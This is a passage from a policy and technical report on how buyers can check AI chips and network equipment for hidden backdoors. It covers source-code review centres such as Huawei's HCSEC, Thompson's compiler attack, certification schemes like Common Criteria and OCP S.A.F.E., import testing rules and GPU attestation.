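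Ideally, a reviewer would compile the code in the review room and take home a cryptographic fingerprint of the result, which takes only 64 characters to write down. The buyer could then compare it with the fingerprint of the software on its own equipment. Without some comparison of this kind, the buyer cannot tell whether its equipment runs the code that was reviewed.

Microsoft's Government Security Program, which is open only to national governments, launched in January 2003 to give them controlled access to Windows source code (Microsoft, 2003). NATO and a Russian government communications agency signed up early, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003), but governments under US trade embargoes could not join. By 2004, about 60 governments qualified. Redmond Channel Partner's *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office*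 (2004) reports that the main condition was a legal system that would discourage the government from taking Microsoft's intellectual property.

Participants can now read selected code through a secure, searchable, read-only web portal. Microsoft typically requires agencies to use the portal before they visit a Transparency Center for deeper analysis. When the Singapore centre opened, Siew (2016) reported in *Microsoft opens up source code, offers cyber security expertise to governments* that governments could examine the code there with their own tools.

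Both programmes still appear to be running. Microsoft's documentation described its programme as active in 2026, although its pages give different numbers of centres. *Transparency Centers* lists four, while *Program Overview* lists five, including one in China. Cisco still offered its question-and-answer document among the *Resources* on its website in August 2026. The company does not name participants without their consent and typically does not publish results, so outsiders cannot tell how often customers use the service or what they find.

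### The Huawei centre in Britain

Much more is known about the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where reviewers spent years reading the Chinese telecoms company's code. The centre opened in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government, to examine Huawei equipment that British phone and internet companies used or planned to use.

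Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee warned of "Huawei effectively policing themselves" and called for the signals intelligence agency GCHQ to take over, according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT's Chinese Kit* (2013). The government's national security adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed the arrangement and decided against a GCHQ takeover. His review, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), argued that only Huawei employees would keep complete access to the company's code and engineers. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for anyone else.

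The government also strengthened its control over the centre. GCHQ took the lead in choosing senior managers, and in 2014 an Oversight Board began to supervise the centre's work. The head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy and other members from Huawei, government departments and telecoms operators. If the members disagreed, GCHQ could decide. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* says that staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, but it did not assess the quality of the technical work.

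The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. The NCSC wanted it to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. The centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases it could delay giving Huawei the details so that Britain could protect itself first, as it did in 2019. Cisco has published no comparable right for its visitors.

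In 2018 the reviewers reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. In one release of the software for a 4G base station, they counted 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. A later release had six full copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

The reviewers also found code that could mislead a reader. Programs often copy data from one area of memory to another, and an attacker may be able to take control if the data overflows its destination. Huawei's coding rules therefore required a safe copying function that checks the destination's size. Some lines kept the safe function's name but redirected it to the unsafe one, which ignores the size. Someone who read only the rest of the program would think it followed the rules. The Board thought developers might in some cases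 be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

None of this proved that Huawei had planted a backdoor. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Guo Ping, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, presented the Board's report as confirmation that the company's equipment has no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The report does not support that claim, because the NCSC's judgement covered only the defects the centre had found, and the centre could not yet show that it had read the code running in British networks.

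Reviewers also have trouble establishing intent from source code. A programmer who wants a hidden way in can leave out a size check and later call it a mistake. One deliberate flaw would be very hard to pick out among several hundred genuine mistakes. Code with many mistakes therefore makes a review less informative, even when the vendor is honest.

The amount of code is a problem too. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 5,000 hours, or roughly three working years, to read a million lines once. The centre used automated tools to scan whole products because its staff could not have analysed them effectively without such tools.

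### Matching the code to the product

A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a device executes. Binary equivalence means that the software running on the device was built from exactly the source code the reviewers examined. In principle, reviewers can check this simply by compiling the source code themselves and comparing the result with the vendor's binary.

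HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that a delivery team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised complete code in December 2016 and finished redelivering it in 2017. The reviewers noticed that all the new packages contained more code than the old ones, so the centre had been examining incomplete source code for about its first six years.

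Even with complete code, the builds often did not match. Huawei compiled its software on virtual machines (simulated computers), and many still contained source code and other leftovers from earlier jobs. Some compilers were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and some could produce different binaries from the same source. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. HCSEC could not easily recreate many of these conditions in Banbury.

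By early 2018, engineers from both sides had made one product build repeatably. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked. By the end of 2019, nine years after it opened, the centre had verified eight builds. Huawei promised to extend this verification to every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found that progress on binary equivalence was in line with expectations but that software quality had not improved overall.

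Each verified build also covered only one version of a product. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software. Huawei said all five came from a global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence for this and could not rely on research done in other countries. A buyer worried about targeted functions in AI chips would face the same problem.

In its 2018 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board offered only "limited assurance" because nobody could trace the reviewed source code through to the software that operators were running. A year later, its reasons also included Huawei's poor engineering and lack of a convincing plan to improve. The Board was judging whether the centre could keep supplying the information needed to manage the risks in the long term, and it stressed that it was not rating the security of British networks at the time.

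Limited assurance therefore did not certify, even in part, that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors. It also depended on the reviewers' experience with particular products. They had learned over years of work where the defects were, and the NCSC warned that new products would be harder to manage. AI chips would pose this problem more often, since vendors replace them every year or two.

### Thompson's compiler and the replies to it

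Even if a vendor avoids all of Huawei's mistakes and the buyer can compile the code into exactly the binary on the device, that binary could still contain a backdoor. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson described a compiler altered to insert a secret password whenever it compiled Unix's login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he described a second alteration that recognised when the compiler was compiling its own source code and inserted both alterations into the new compiler. An attacker needs to compile the altered source code only once and can then restore the clean version. Every new version of the compiler built with the infected one will also be infected, even though no source file contains the backdoor. Similarly, a reviewer could read every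 line of a GPU's firmware source code, compile it with the vendor's recommended compiler and get a file that exactly matches the shipped firmware, with the same backdoor in both.

One common safeguard is a reproducible build. Developers remove accidental differences, such as compilation time or file order, so that anyone who uses the same source code and tools gets an identical binary. If several organisations do this independently, they can detect tampering with the vendor's build machine, because the vendor's binary will not match theirs. Reproducible builds would have addressed much of the trouble in Banbury. They do not defeat Thompson's attack, because everyone who uses the infected compiler will get the same infected binary.

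The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a more direct reply, diverse double-compiling. The buyer has a suspect compiler A, its source code s, and an unrelated compiler T. If compile(s, X) means the result of translating s with compiler X, the buyer makes two new compilers:

B = compile(s, T)

C = compile(s, B)

B will usually be a different file from A, because T chooses different machine instructions. But if T works correctly, B will behave as the source code s specifies. If A is clean, it should behave the same way, so A and B should produce identical files when they compile s. If the vendor made A by compiling s with an earlier copy of A, then C should match A exactly. If A is infected, C will normally differ from A.

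T can have flaws, as long as it translates s correctly and does not contain the same attack. An attacker would therefore have to infect two unrelated compilers in compatible ways. The method also requires compilers that always give the same output for the same input, and some of Huawei's compilers did not. Wheeler tried the method on several real compilers, including the widely used GCC, and it exposed one that contained a deliberate attack. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read that code.

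### From RTL to silicon

Thompson's argument applies to chips with little change. Engineers use a synthesis tool, which works much like a compiler, to turn the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. An infected synthesis tool could add a hardware trojan to a clean design.

These defenses are harder to apply to chip design. A buyer could use diverse double-compiling to check a synthesis tool if it had the tool's source code, but the leading commercial tools are closed. The buyer could instead run the RTL through two unrelated tools, but the resulting netlists would use different gates and so would not match bit for bit. Comparing them would require formal equivalence checking, which tests mathematically whether two circuits have the same logic.

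Other software then turns the netlist into a layout, the geometric pattern that the factory prints. Along the way, engineers add test circuits that let the factory read the chip's internal state. These circuits could also serve as a backdoor if they remain accessible after sale. Engineers sometimes fix late errors directly in the netlist, and the RTL may not reflect those fixes. Some parts, such as memory interfaces, may come from other companies as finished layouts with no readable RTL. To reproduce the whole process, the buyer would need the vendor's tools and settings as well as confidential files from the factory.

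A buyer cannot confirm that a manufactured chip matches the reviewed layout by recompiling it, as they could with software, or by calculating a fingerprint, as they could with a file. They have to examine the chip itself or trust the factory. The layout also does not show how the vendor set the fuses on each chip. Those settings can make chips with the same circuits behave differently, so a vendor could use them for a targeted function.

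Hardware also strained the Huawei centre. After the United States placed Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019, the company began to replace American components in its products. The Oversight Board expected the centre to need more hardware analysis to give the same confidence, which might limit the number of products it could examine. In July 2020, as the government announced Huawei's removal from British 5G networks, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it was concerned that tighter American restrictions would prevent it from providing enough assurance about them.

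The listing also made it harder for the reviewers at HCSEC to obtain some of their security tools, because HCSEC was then part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the list too. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved HCSEC into a separate company that was not on the list but that Huawei still owned indirectly.

### Which GPU software is open

Buyers of AI chips can already read some of the code because the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD publish parts of their GPU software. Neither company publishes the layers closest to the chip.

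| Layer | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's kernel part | Open source | Open source and part of Linux |
| Main computing software | CUDA: main components closed | ROCm: mostly open source |
| Firmware on the GPU | Mostly closed, signed binaries | Mostly closed, signed binaries |
| Boot code in the chip | Closed | Closed |
| RTL and layout | Closed | Closed |

Nvidia began publishing the source code for its driver's kernel modules in 2022. The published modules work only with GPUs that have a GPU System Processor, which now does much of the work that the driver used to do on the host computer. The firmware for this processor is a signed file of tens of megabytes, and Nvidia does not publish its source code. Buyers can therefore read the code that sends requests to the GPU, but much of the code that carries out those requests remains hidden.

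AMD's customers can read more source code than Nvidia's. ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, includes an open-source compiler and open-source libraries for AI calculations, so a buyer can inspect and rebuild most of the software that runs on the host. AMD's firmware poses much the same problem for buyers as Nvidia's.

Publishing the code lets everyone check that they have the same version, whereas a vendor could show each visitor a different one in a supervised review. Buyers can also compile the published driver themselves and install the result, so they don't need to prove that the vendor's binary matches the source code. They could even add code that records every command the driver sends to the GPU.

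Even if Nvidia published the source code for its firmware, buyers could not run a version they had compiled themselves, because Nvidia's GPUs accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A buyer would instead have to compile the code and check that the result matched Nvidia's file in everything except the signature. It would then need evidence that the GPU had loaded that file.

An open-source driver would mainly help buyers find hidden functions that depend on host software. It might have revealed the driver's part of the 2021 mining limiter, but it would not reveal a timer built entirely into the GPU.

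### Why vendors refuse

The most obvious reason for a vendor to refuse a review is to protect its designs from competitors. The RTL of a leading AI chip contains years of expensive engineering, and Huawei sells competing chips in China. A reviewer could remember useful ideas without copying any files. Cisco decides case by case whether to admit customers that might also be competitors.

Vendors also have a security reason to refuse access. Someone who reads the code to look for backdoors will also find ordinary mistakes, which a hostile agency might exploit rather than report. Cisco's contract requires visitors to report vulnerabilities, but Cisco could hardly tell if someone did not report one. This objection has some force, although skilled attackers can find flaws in closed code too. Microsoft accepted the risk in 2003 when it gave the Russian agency access to its source code. The danger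 is probably greater for GPU firmware, because a serious flaw could affect data centres in the vendor's own country, and a flaw in the permanent boot code could never be repaired.

Export law may prevent a vendor from showing its source code or chip design to foreign buyers. The United States controls exports of the technology needed to develop advanced chips as well as the chips themselves, and showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even within the United States. Permission to sell the H20 in China would therefore not by itself allow Nvidia to show Chinese officials its RTL. American export rules generally do not cover technology that a company has made public, so it might be legally easier for Nvidia to publish a piece of code than to show it privately to one Chinese customer, but Nvidia would then lose the trade secret.

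Some trade agreements limit when governments can demand source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each government from requiring access to source code owned by a company from another member as a condition of import or sale. It makes an exception for regulators and courts that need the code for a specific investigation. The Trans-Pacific trade agreement CPTPP has a narrower rule that covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure. Neither agreement protects an American vendor from a Chinese demand, because China is not a party to the first and the United States is not a party to the second. Vendors may still offer a review voluntarily under both agreements. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a similar rule at the World Trade Organization, partly to keep room to regulate technology companies.

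Chinese law may make American vendors still more reluctant to let buyers read their chip designs. On 30 November 2026, three US agencies warned companies about six Chinese decrees. Stan (2026) reports in *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* that one of them, Decree 842, creates new ways to cancel the legal protection of foreign semiconductor designs and lets Chinese companies challenge that protection. The state can also license a protected design without the owner's consent in a national emergency. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' assessment the next day, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026).

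These provisions affect who may use a design and do not require a vendor to show buyers its RTL. But they make voluntary review riskier, because a vendor that cannot count on legal protection has to rely more on secrecy. Microsoft's original programme admitted only governments whose laws would discourage them from taking its intellectual property. An American chip designer that applied the same test in 2026 would have reason to turn China down.

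## Independent audits and security certificates

A vendor that refuses to show its source code to every foreign buyer may agree to show it to one independent auditor. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, examines the product and publishes a conclusion that any buyer can use. This keeps the designs away from competitors and foreign agencies, and buyers do not each have to review the same code.

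A buyer that relies on an independent audit has to trust the auditor instead of its own engineers. The auditor might lack the skill to find a well-made backdoor, or might keep quiet about one because the vendor is paying for the audit. The vendor might have shown the auditor only part of the code, as happened for years at the Huawei centre in Banbury. The audit might also be excellent but answer a different question from the buyer's, which is the usual problem with hidden functions.

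### How Common Criteria works

Common Criteria is the main international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. An Nvidia product received a certificate under it in February 2026, and *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (Brown, 2026) describes the evaluation. The product is a hypervisor, software that lets several operating systems share one computer without interfering with each other. It runs on Orin, an Nvidia chip for cars, not on a data-centre GPU.

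The process starts with a security target, a document in which the vendor sets out the product's security functions, the threats they should resist and the assumptions made about the product's surroundings. The revision history in NVIDIA (2025) shows that the company was still changing the hypervisor's security target in December 2025, partly in response to comments during the evaluation. For some types of product, governments and buyers write a standard set of requirements called a protection profile, which makes it harder for a vendor to leave out an inconvenient threat.

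The vendor also hires the laboratory that evaluates its product. Nvidia sponsored the evaluation of its hypervisor, and SGS Brightsight, a commercial laboratory in Delft, carried it out. TrustCB, a company that works with the Dutch interior ministry, licenses such laboratories, oversees their evaluations and issues the certificates.

The evaluation assurance level (EAL) sets how thoroughly the laboratory examines a product, from 1 (least) to 7 (most). A product with a higher level is not necessarily more secure. Nvidia's hypervisor met EAL4 and an added requirement for fixing flaws. At EAL4, the vendor must make the source code of the security functions available, but the evaluators need to examine only a sample of it.

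Brightsight's evaluators repeated Nvidia's complete test plan and added a few tests of their own. They then spent three weeks trying to break the software, one on badly formed inputs, one on whether the software checks that data is authentic, and one on hidden functionality. They found no exploitable vulnerabilities.

The week spent looking for hidden functionality is unusually relevant to a worried buyer, but it is a short time. If such a search had a 10% chance of detecting an existing hidden function and found nothing, a buyer who initially estimated a 20% chance that the chip had one should lower that estimate to about 18%.

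TrustCB issued its certification report on 19 February 2026. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*, a certificate must always come with such a report and the security target, so buyers can read both. They cannot read the laboratory's detailed technical report, which contains confidential information. The paragraph that should clarify the evaluation's scope in the public report on the hypervisor still contains a template instruction telling the writer when to keep a sentence about uncountered threats, although this is not evidence of poor technical work.

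About 30 countries, including the United States and India, have agreed to recognise each other's certificates. For most products, they now do so only up to EAL2, which does not require the laboratory to see source code. A separate European agreement covers levels up to EAL4. The Dutch certificate is therefore recognised at a lower level in the United States and India than in Germany. China belongs to neither agreement and runs its own evaluations under a national version of the standard.

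### The S.A.F.E. programme

Data-centre companies developed a different kind of audit because many of them were separately hiring experts to check the same firmware. Each company kept its results to itself, as Bryankel (2023), in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, explains. In 2023 Microsoft and Google helped the Open Compute Project (OCP), a consortium that shares data-centre hardware designs, to launch a common programme called S.A.F.E. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets out the procedure:

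1. The vendor picks a firm from OCP's list of approved reviewers, and the two agree on what the review will cover.
2. The reviewer checks the vendor's threat model, which lists the likely attackers, the ways they could reach the device and the things that need protecting. If the vendor has no threat model, the reviewer writes one.
3. The reviewer reads the source code of the device's boot code and firmware.
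4. The vendor fixes the problems, and the reviewer checks the fixes.
5. The reviewer gives the vendor a detailed confidential report and prepares a short one for publication.

The short report lists the vulnerabilities with a severity score for each and identifies the firmware by its cryptographic fingerprint. The reviewer signs the report digitally. A buyer can therefore check that the review covered the exact version it received, though this check is of little use unless the reviewer has also established binary equivalence. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) lists the vendor's firmware build environment among the things the firm reviews.

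Reviewers also have to describe sensitive functions even if they work as the vendor intended. The framework mentions remote updates, remote management, "command and control functionality" and debugging features. A reviewer who found an undisclosed shutdown command in the firmware should therefore report it. This makes the review more useful than a standard Common Criteria evaluation for a buyer worried about hidden functions.

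The framework gives hardware less attention. Scope 1, the basic review, covers code and architecture. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between protected parts of the device, and Scope 3 adds resistance to physical attacks. IOActive recommends reading the chip's design code (RTL) in a Scope 3 review, mainly for security components such as the root of trust. A reviewer could therefore follow the whole framework without examining the circuit that controls a GPU's power, where Yuyuan Tantian imagined a trojan.

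S.A.F.E. has no pass mark. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) stresses that a review shows only that an approved firm followed a common approach. But the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* promises vendors "approved product" status and a logo, which a buyer could easily take to mean that the review found no problems.

The vendor also controls publication. It can hold back a finding, or the whole report, while it fixes a problem, typically for up to 90 days. Kondziela and colleagues add that the reviewer publishes nothing unless the vendor asks. A vendor that dislikes the findings can choose not to ask, so the published reports probably look better than the reviews as a whole. The reviewer, however, can refuse to issue a report if the vendor withheld too much information.

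In January 2026 OCP added a list of security requirements called S.O.L.I.D., which covers accelerators as well as servers and network equipment, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. S.O.L.I.D. calls for a S.A.F.E. review with a published report. Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, also recommends that devices check two signatures on their firmware, the vendor's and the customer's. The vendor could then change the firmware only with the customer's approval, though this would not remove a hidden function already present.

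### What AI accelerators have

No data-centre AI accelerator appears to hold a Common Criteria certificate as of late 2026. The evidence for S.A.F.E. is also limited. In October 2023 Bryankel wrote that AMD was one of the first companies to prototype a short public audit of its MI300X GPU. A buyer can learn little from that about the firmware AMD ships three years later. There seems to be no comparable public report on Nvidia's H20 or H200.

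Nvidia has a narrower certificate for the H100. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announces that the GPU has met Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, an American and Canadian standard for the parts of a product that encrypt data and handle keys. Corsec, which helped Nvidia through the process, gives no date, but the dates of certificates with nearby numbers in atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* suggest late July or early August 2026, more than three years after the H100 went on sale. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that a module for Nvidia's newer Vera processor entered review on 16 September 2026.

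These certificates are probably the closest public match for the "independent validation" that NVIDIA recommended in its 2025 denial, but they do not address China's accusation. A kill switch could itself use validated encryption to check that a shutdown command came from the right sender.

### Why a certificate rarely rules out a hidden function

An evaluator mainly checks whether the functions in the security target work as the vendor describes them. A hidden function is not in the target, because the vendor has not disclosed it. Evaluators may find one anyway, especially if they set aside time to look, but a product can meet every requirement in its target and still contain a hidden function.

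Brown's report covers four software files. It treats the Orin chip that runs them as part of their operating environment, so the certificate does not rule out a hardware trojan in the chip. The result applies only to version 6.0.9.3.1, and only if the customer follows Nvidia's guidance and meets the target's assumptions. A certificate for a data-centre GPU would go out of date quickly, since Nvidia's driver releases often include new firmware.

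Laboratories can also miss problems in the functions they do examine. Many computers have a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip or piece of firmware that stores secret keys and uses them to sign messages. In 2019 Daniel Moghimi, Berk Sunar, Thomas Eisenbarth and Nadia Heninger showed in *TPM-FAIL* that they could recover these keys from some modules by measuring how long each signature took.

The attack works because a common type of signature, ECDSA, needs a new random number k each time. The number is related to the private key d by the equation

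k = s⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

An attacker can know everything in this equation except k and d. The signature consists of r and s, h is a fingerprint of the message, and n is a public constant. One equation is normally not enough to find two unknowns. But the vulnerable modules signed slightly faster when k was unusually small, meaning it began with several zeros. The researchers collected the fastest signatures and used a mathematical technique called lattice reduction to find the one key d that made k small in all of them.

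One of the vulnerable modules was an STMicroelectronics chip with a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+. The researchers recovered its key from fewer than 40,000 signatures. For Intel's firmware module, they needed about 1,300 signatures, and the calculation took less than two minutes. They also recovered a server's key over a network by timing 45,000 connection attempts.

TPM-FAIL was a flaw, not a backdoor, and there is no sign that either company introduced it deliberately. But a TPM's main purpose is to protect keys, so the flaw was in the function that the evaluators should have examined most closely. A deliberate hidden function would be harder to find, because its designer would try to conceal it and the laboratory would have no document showing where to look.

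### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under both Common Criteria and S.A.F.E., the vendor normally chooses and pays the laboratory that examines its product, so strict laboratories risk losing customers to lenient ones. The main check against this is the body that approves the laboratories, such as TrustCB or OCP's technical committee.

OCP puts new reviewers on probation for a year and then renews its approval for one to three years at a time. It can withdraw approval at any point, for example if a reviewer loses control of its signing key or endorses firmware with a built-in password. A reviewer must not be controlled by a company it audits or have ties to a firm that sells vulnerabilities.

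These rules do not create much distance between the people involved. The Open Compute Project started with three reviewers: Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group. IOActive advertises that its chief technology officer helped start the programme while working at Microsoft, and that another of its directors co-wrote the requirements for reviewers. It also offers vendors a "long-term partnership". Few people specialise in firmware security, so some overlap is hard to avoid, but an auditor that wants to keep a client for years has a reason to soften its criticism.

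The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

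Chip buyers could copy much of this. They could require vendors to pay into a common fund, choose the laboratory at random and have a second one repeat part of the work. The repeat would be less informative than in Gujarat, where a second inspector could measure a chimney's emissions again, because two laboratories may both miss the same backdoor. A better check would be to give laboratories some firmware with a deliberately planted backdoor and see how many find it. This would give a rough estimate of how reliable a clean report is.

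### What importing governments require

Some governments require testing of certain imports. The rules vary in how far they cover AI chips, and none of those below requires routine testing of accelerators for hidden functions.

| Rule | Dates | Main requirement | Does it reach AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's cybersecurity review | Current measures in force since February 2022 | Operators of critical infrastructure must seek review of purchases that may affect national security | It can, particularly through servers |
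| China's "secure and reliable" evaluations | First results in December 2023 | Vendors submit products for listing | The first lists covered ordinary processors, operating systems and databases |
| India's camera rules | In force since April 2025 | Internet-connected security cameras must pass laboratory tests | No |
| EU certification scheme (EUCC) | In operation since February 2025 | Voluntary evaluation based on Common Criteria | It can, if the vendor applies |
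| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 | Connected products must meet security requirements | Yes, in general |

China's cybersecurity review has the most force. The regulator can start a review itself, and it considers whether someone could use a product to control or disrupt critical infrastructure. It also considers whether political or trade disputes could interrupt the supply, which no laboratory can test. When Micron failed its review in 2023, the regulator announced that the company's products had serious security problems but published no technical details, so other vendors could learn almost nothing about what evidence would have been enough.

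The "secure and reliable" evaluations are a separate scheme for products that government bodies and sensitive industries may buy. Applicants must submit source code and development documents, but the evaluators also give weight to how much of the design and production took place in China. A foreign chip would therefore be at a disadvantage even if it had no hidden functions. China's compulsory product certificate mainly concerns electrical safety, and NVIDIA says its DGX H100/H200 server does not need one.

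India's camera rules are more specific about technical evidence. Reuters reported in May 2025 that laboratories could ask for source code if a camera used its maker's own communication protocol, and that Indian officials could inspect factories abroad. The Chinese company Xiaomi complained that its application had stalled over questions about its Chinese manufacturers. India also tests the security of telecoms equipment such as routers. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the government was considering a source-code requirement for smartphones, but the government denied considering one. These measures do not cover AI accelerators, but they show what India might ask for if it regulated them.

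No general EU rule requires GPU vendors to use the EUCC scheme, but the Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Since September 2026 manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their products. From December 2027 they will also have to protect new products against unauthorised access and provide security updates.

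An undisclosed remote shutdown function would be hard to reconcile with the Act, but the Act will let most manufacturers assess their own products. Manufacturers of processors with security-related functions will need an outside assessor unless they follow recognised standards. A GPU contains security processors, but the Act classifies products by their core function, so this stricter rule may not apply to GPUs. In January 2026 the European Commission also proposed powers to restrict suppliers from countries that it considers a cybersecurity concern. Like China and India, it was considering products' origin as well as their laboratory results.

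### American tests of chips bound for China

The United States introduced its own testing requirement for AI chips in January 2026, to protect American interests rather than the buyer's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials decide case by case whether to license exports to China of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips. Officials had previously refused such licences by default. One condition of a licence is that an outside laboratory examines every shipment before it leaves the United States.

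The laboratory has to confirm the chip's processing performance, its memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of its other connections, and the amount of memory in its package. Under the rule, processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of roughly 15,800, below the limit of 21,000.

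These figures must be at or below those in the licence application. The test is therefore meant to catch a chip more powerful than the exporter declared, and a chip that secretly ran slowly would pass. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the testing would verify "performance and security", but the rule does not require any search for undeclared functions.

The laboratory may also test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip. If 100 chips in a shipment of 10,000 contained a targeted function, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and the performance test would probably not reveal anything unusual about it.

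The rule bars the laboratory from having a financial stake in any party to the sale or gaining anything from the export except its fee. But the exporter names the laboratory, and the Bureau can disqualify it at any time and for any reason. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and be free of Chinese control. It may be independent of Nvidia, but a Chinese buyer also worries about the American government.

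The shipping route is a further problem for such a buyer, because the new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through American territory on its way to China. Someone could tamper with it there, and American officials had reportedly already hidden trackers in some chip shipments. No Chinese buyer appears to have publicly raised this objection to the laboratory tests, and the rule is not evidence that anyone has tampered with a chip. A cautious buyer would still want to know which units the laboratory had handled, so that it could examine those first. The rule requires the laboratory's certificate to go to the exporter and then to the Bureau, but it does not require anyone to give it to the buyer.

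## Attestation: what a chip can prove about itself

An audit or source-code review covers one version of a chip's firmware, so a buyer that trusts the reviewers still has to check whether its own GPUs run that version. The usual method is attestation, in which a device makes a signed statement about its identity and its measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware or settings loaded on it. The buyer compares the measurements with reference values, the values the vendor says are correct.

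### One exchange with an H100

Nvidia's H100 has a secret identity key in its fuses. At start-up, the GPU combines this key with measurements of some of its firmware to calculate a second key, the attestation key, so changing that firmware changes the attestation key. The GPU then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

Gu and colleagues reconstructed the rest of the process by intercepting calls in Nvidia's verification tools and driver. The verifier, the program that does the checking, runs in a protected virtual machine on the same server.

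1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU and cover the attestation key and the identity key. The other three, including Nvidia's root certificate, come from the driver. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because someone who had tampered with the driver could have supplied a false one.
2. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
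3. It sends the GPU a fresh random number, called a nonce, and requests a report.
4. The GPU returns the nonce, 64 measurements, and details that identify its driver and firmware versions. It signs all this with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It then downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions, in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests.
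6. It compares the two sets of values. If any measurement does not match, the GPU fails. If everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to start work.

In symbols, a GPU passes the last two steps if

verify(pk, (N, m₁, …, m₆₄), σ) = true, and mᵢ ∈ Gᵢ for each i

Here pk is the public half of the attestation key, N is the nonce, the m's are the measurements and σ is the signature. Gᵢ is the set of values Nvidia allows for measurement i.

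The nonce keeps an attacker from saving a good report, installing altered firmware and then sending the old report when the verifier requests a new one. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the verifier's results for each GPU, including whether the nonce matched and whether the measurements did.

### What a pass shows

An Nvidia page says that a pass shows the GPU is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware, which is a fair summary if Nvidia is honest. The page also says attestation confirms that systems are "operating as intended". That goes too far, because a fingerprint identifies a file without revealing what its code does. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's confidential computing for server processors, says more accurately that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct".

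For example, suppose Nvidia's official firmware contained a hidden licence check that could stop the chip. Nvidia would have calculated its reference values from that firmware, so a GPU with the licence check would pass attestation, while one with the check removed would fail.

Attestation might not detect a hidden circuit. NVIDIA says the measurements cover firmware, fixed hardware settings, the state of the hardware after start-up and some settings that change during use. Yuyuan Tantian's imagined power circuit, which cuts the supply after 500 hours, would not need to change any of these, so a GPU that contained it could pass attestation every day until it stopped working.

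Attestation on the H100 is also part of a system meant to keep data secret and unaltered. Gu and colleagues note that this system is not designed to keep the GPU available, and that anyone who controls the host computer can interrupt the GPU's work at will. The system is therefore not meant to protect against remote shutdown, one of the main accusations against the H20.

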